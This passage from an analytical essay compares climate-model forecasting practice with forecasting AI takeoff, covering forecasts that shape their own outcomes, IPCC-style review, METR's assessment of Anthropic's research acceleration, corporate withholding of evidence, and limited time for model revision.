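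Climate scientists extrapolate too, but for the physics they can draw on ice ages and other past climates far outside modern experience.

Fast feedback helps expert panels most, and it also lets forecasters score their own adjustments. But these tests mostly cover the run-up to takeoff. We will learn more about takeoff itself if the tests also cover which research tasks AI has sped up and which still take as long as before.

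### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning about climate change can help prevent the warming it describes. Expected warming has fallen since about 2010, but Hausfather thinks we largely cannot know how much of the fall came from policy and cheaper technology rather than from poor assumptions in the old scenarios.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If models project that solar power will stay expensive, governments may buy less of it, which would keep it expensive for longer. Germany spent over a hundred billion dollars on renewables while they were still expensive, and Grubb and colleagues credit this spending with much of the later fall in price.

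AI companies and investors pay attention to forecasts. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in February 2026 that the whole technology world sometimes seemed to be waiting for the next update to METR's graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said that many people first encountered the idea that AI will matter a great deal through METR's benchmark.

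It is harder to tell whether the attention speeds takeoff up or slows it down. A forecast of fast takeoff could lead investors to pay for more chips, which would speed it up, or lead governments to intervene, which would slow it down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, citing AI's growing role in building its successors. Two months later, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic's own AI development had sped up.

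Measurements can have consequences too, because developers watch for signs that AI is taking over research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes this as a key capability that companies have said they will monitor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

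Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and included a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. When crossing a threshold can trigger action, the people who report the number have a reason to care which side it falls on.

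All this makes unconditional forecasts harder to grade. If a warning of fast takeoff persuades governments to limit training runs, and takeoff is then slow, the forecaster will look wrong. This is less of a problem for scenarios and forecasts that state the policy they assume. Stating that assumption matters even more for AI than for climate, because a company can stop a training run in a day, while power plants last for decades.

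### Review and independence

The IPCC doesn't run its own models. Volunteer authors assess published research over a cycle of several years. Outside experts comment on one draft, and experts and governments comment on the next. The authors had to answer more than 78,000 comments on the physical science volume of the sixth assessment. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This process is slow and lets governments weaken the wording, but they can't easily disown the summary afterwards.

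The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a faster version of this process. About a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers, but governments do not approve the text line by line. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and must produce a summary report every year. Both efforts can keep up with AI better than the IPCC could, but neither has yet built anything like the IPCC's database of comparable model runs.

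Reviewers of AI takeoff models also have less independent data than reviewers of climate models. When Hausfather and colleagues graded old climate projections, they could use five temperature records from different research groups. For AI, explainer articles treat METR's chart as a public reference point, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. If METR's tasks turn out to be unrepresentative, reviewers have few other long records to use.

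Most climate IAMs come from universities and public research institutes. Their builders can still have outside ties. For example, ClimateWorks, a foundation that campaigns for climate action, helped fund the review by Grubb and colleagues. But anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, so no coal company can withhold the data that a modeler needs to calculate warming.

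An AI company can withhold a great deal of evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it used free access to the company's models and could not have studied the question without that access. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if fast progress is dangerous. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and with government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

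Independent modelers have the same difficulty. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, which is close to what Tadepalli needed. But the company published only totals, so Tadepalli had to infer the share of automated work from METR's time horizons.

Secrecy does the most harm to open model comparisons and replaceable modules, because outsiders can't check a module that a company has fitted to private data. It is less of a problem for tested expert panels, because company employees could give probability ranges without revealing their evidence. A good record on seed questions would give outsiders some reason to trust those ranges. But the employees would still have a financial interest in what people believe about AI, so a panel would also need members from outside the industry.

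### Is there a sound forecast to correct?

A skeptic could object that nearly all these climate practices are corrections, and that a correction is useful only if the original result is roughly right. DICE adds its allowances to a damage estimate based on temperatures from well-tested physics. In a takeoff model, the first step, from computing power to useful ability, may be wrong by a factor of 30 or more on real research. Adding a year for electricity shortages would then make the forecast more detailed but hardly more accurate. A DICE-style table could also give the forecast the kind of credibility that climate models get from their physics.

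Like takeoff forecasters, economists had no sound starting point for the damage function. Thirty years of corrections have not brought them to agreement, but have given critics specific numbers to dispute. Takeoff forecasters could get the same benefit even from a badly wrong model, as long as they present its results as conditional on its equations.

Takeoff forecasters may not have 30 years to revise their models. In climate modeling, one round of revision took six years, from the National Academies' call for a modular framework to EPA's 2023 estimates. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving itself, possibly less than a year away. Even if that is several years too early, forecasters could have time for only one or two such rounds.
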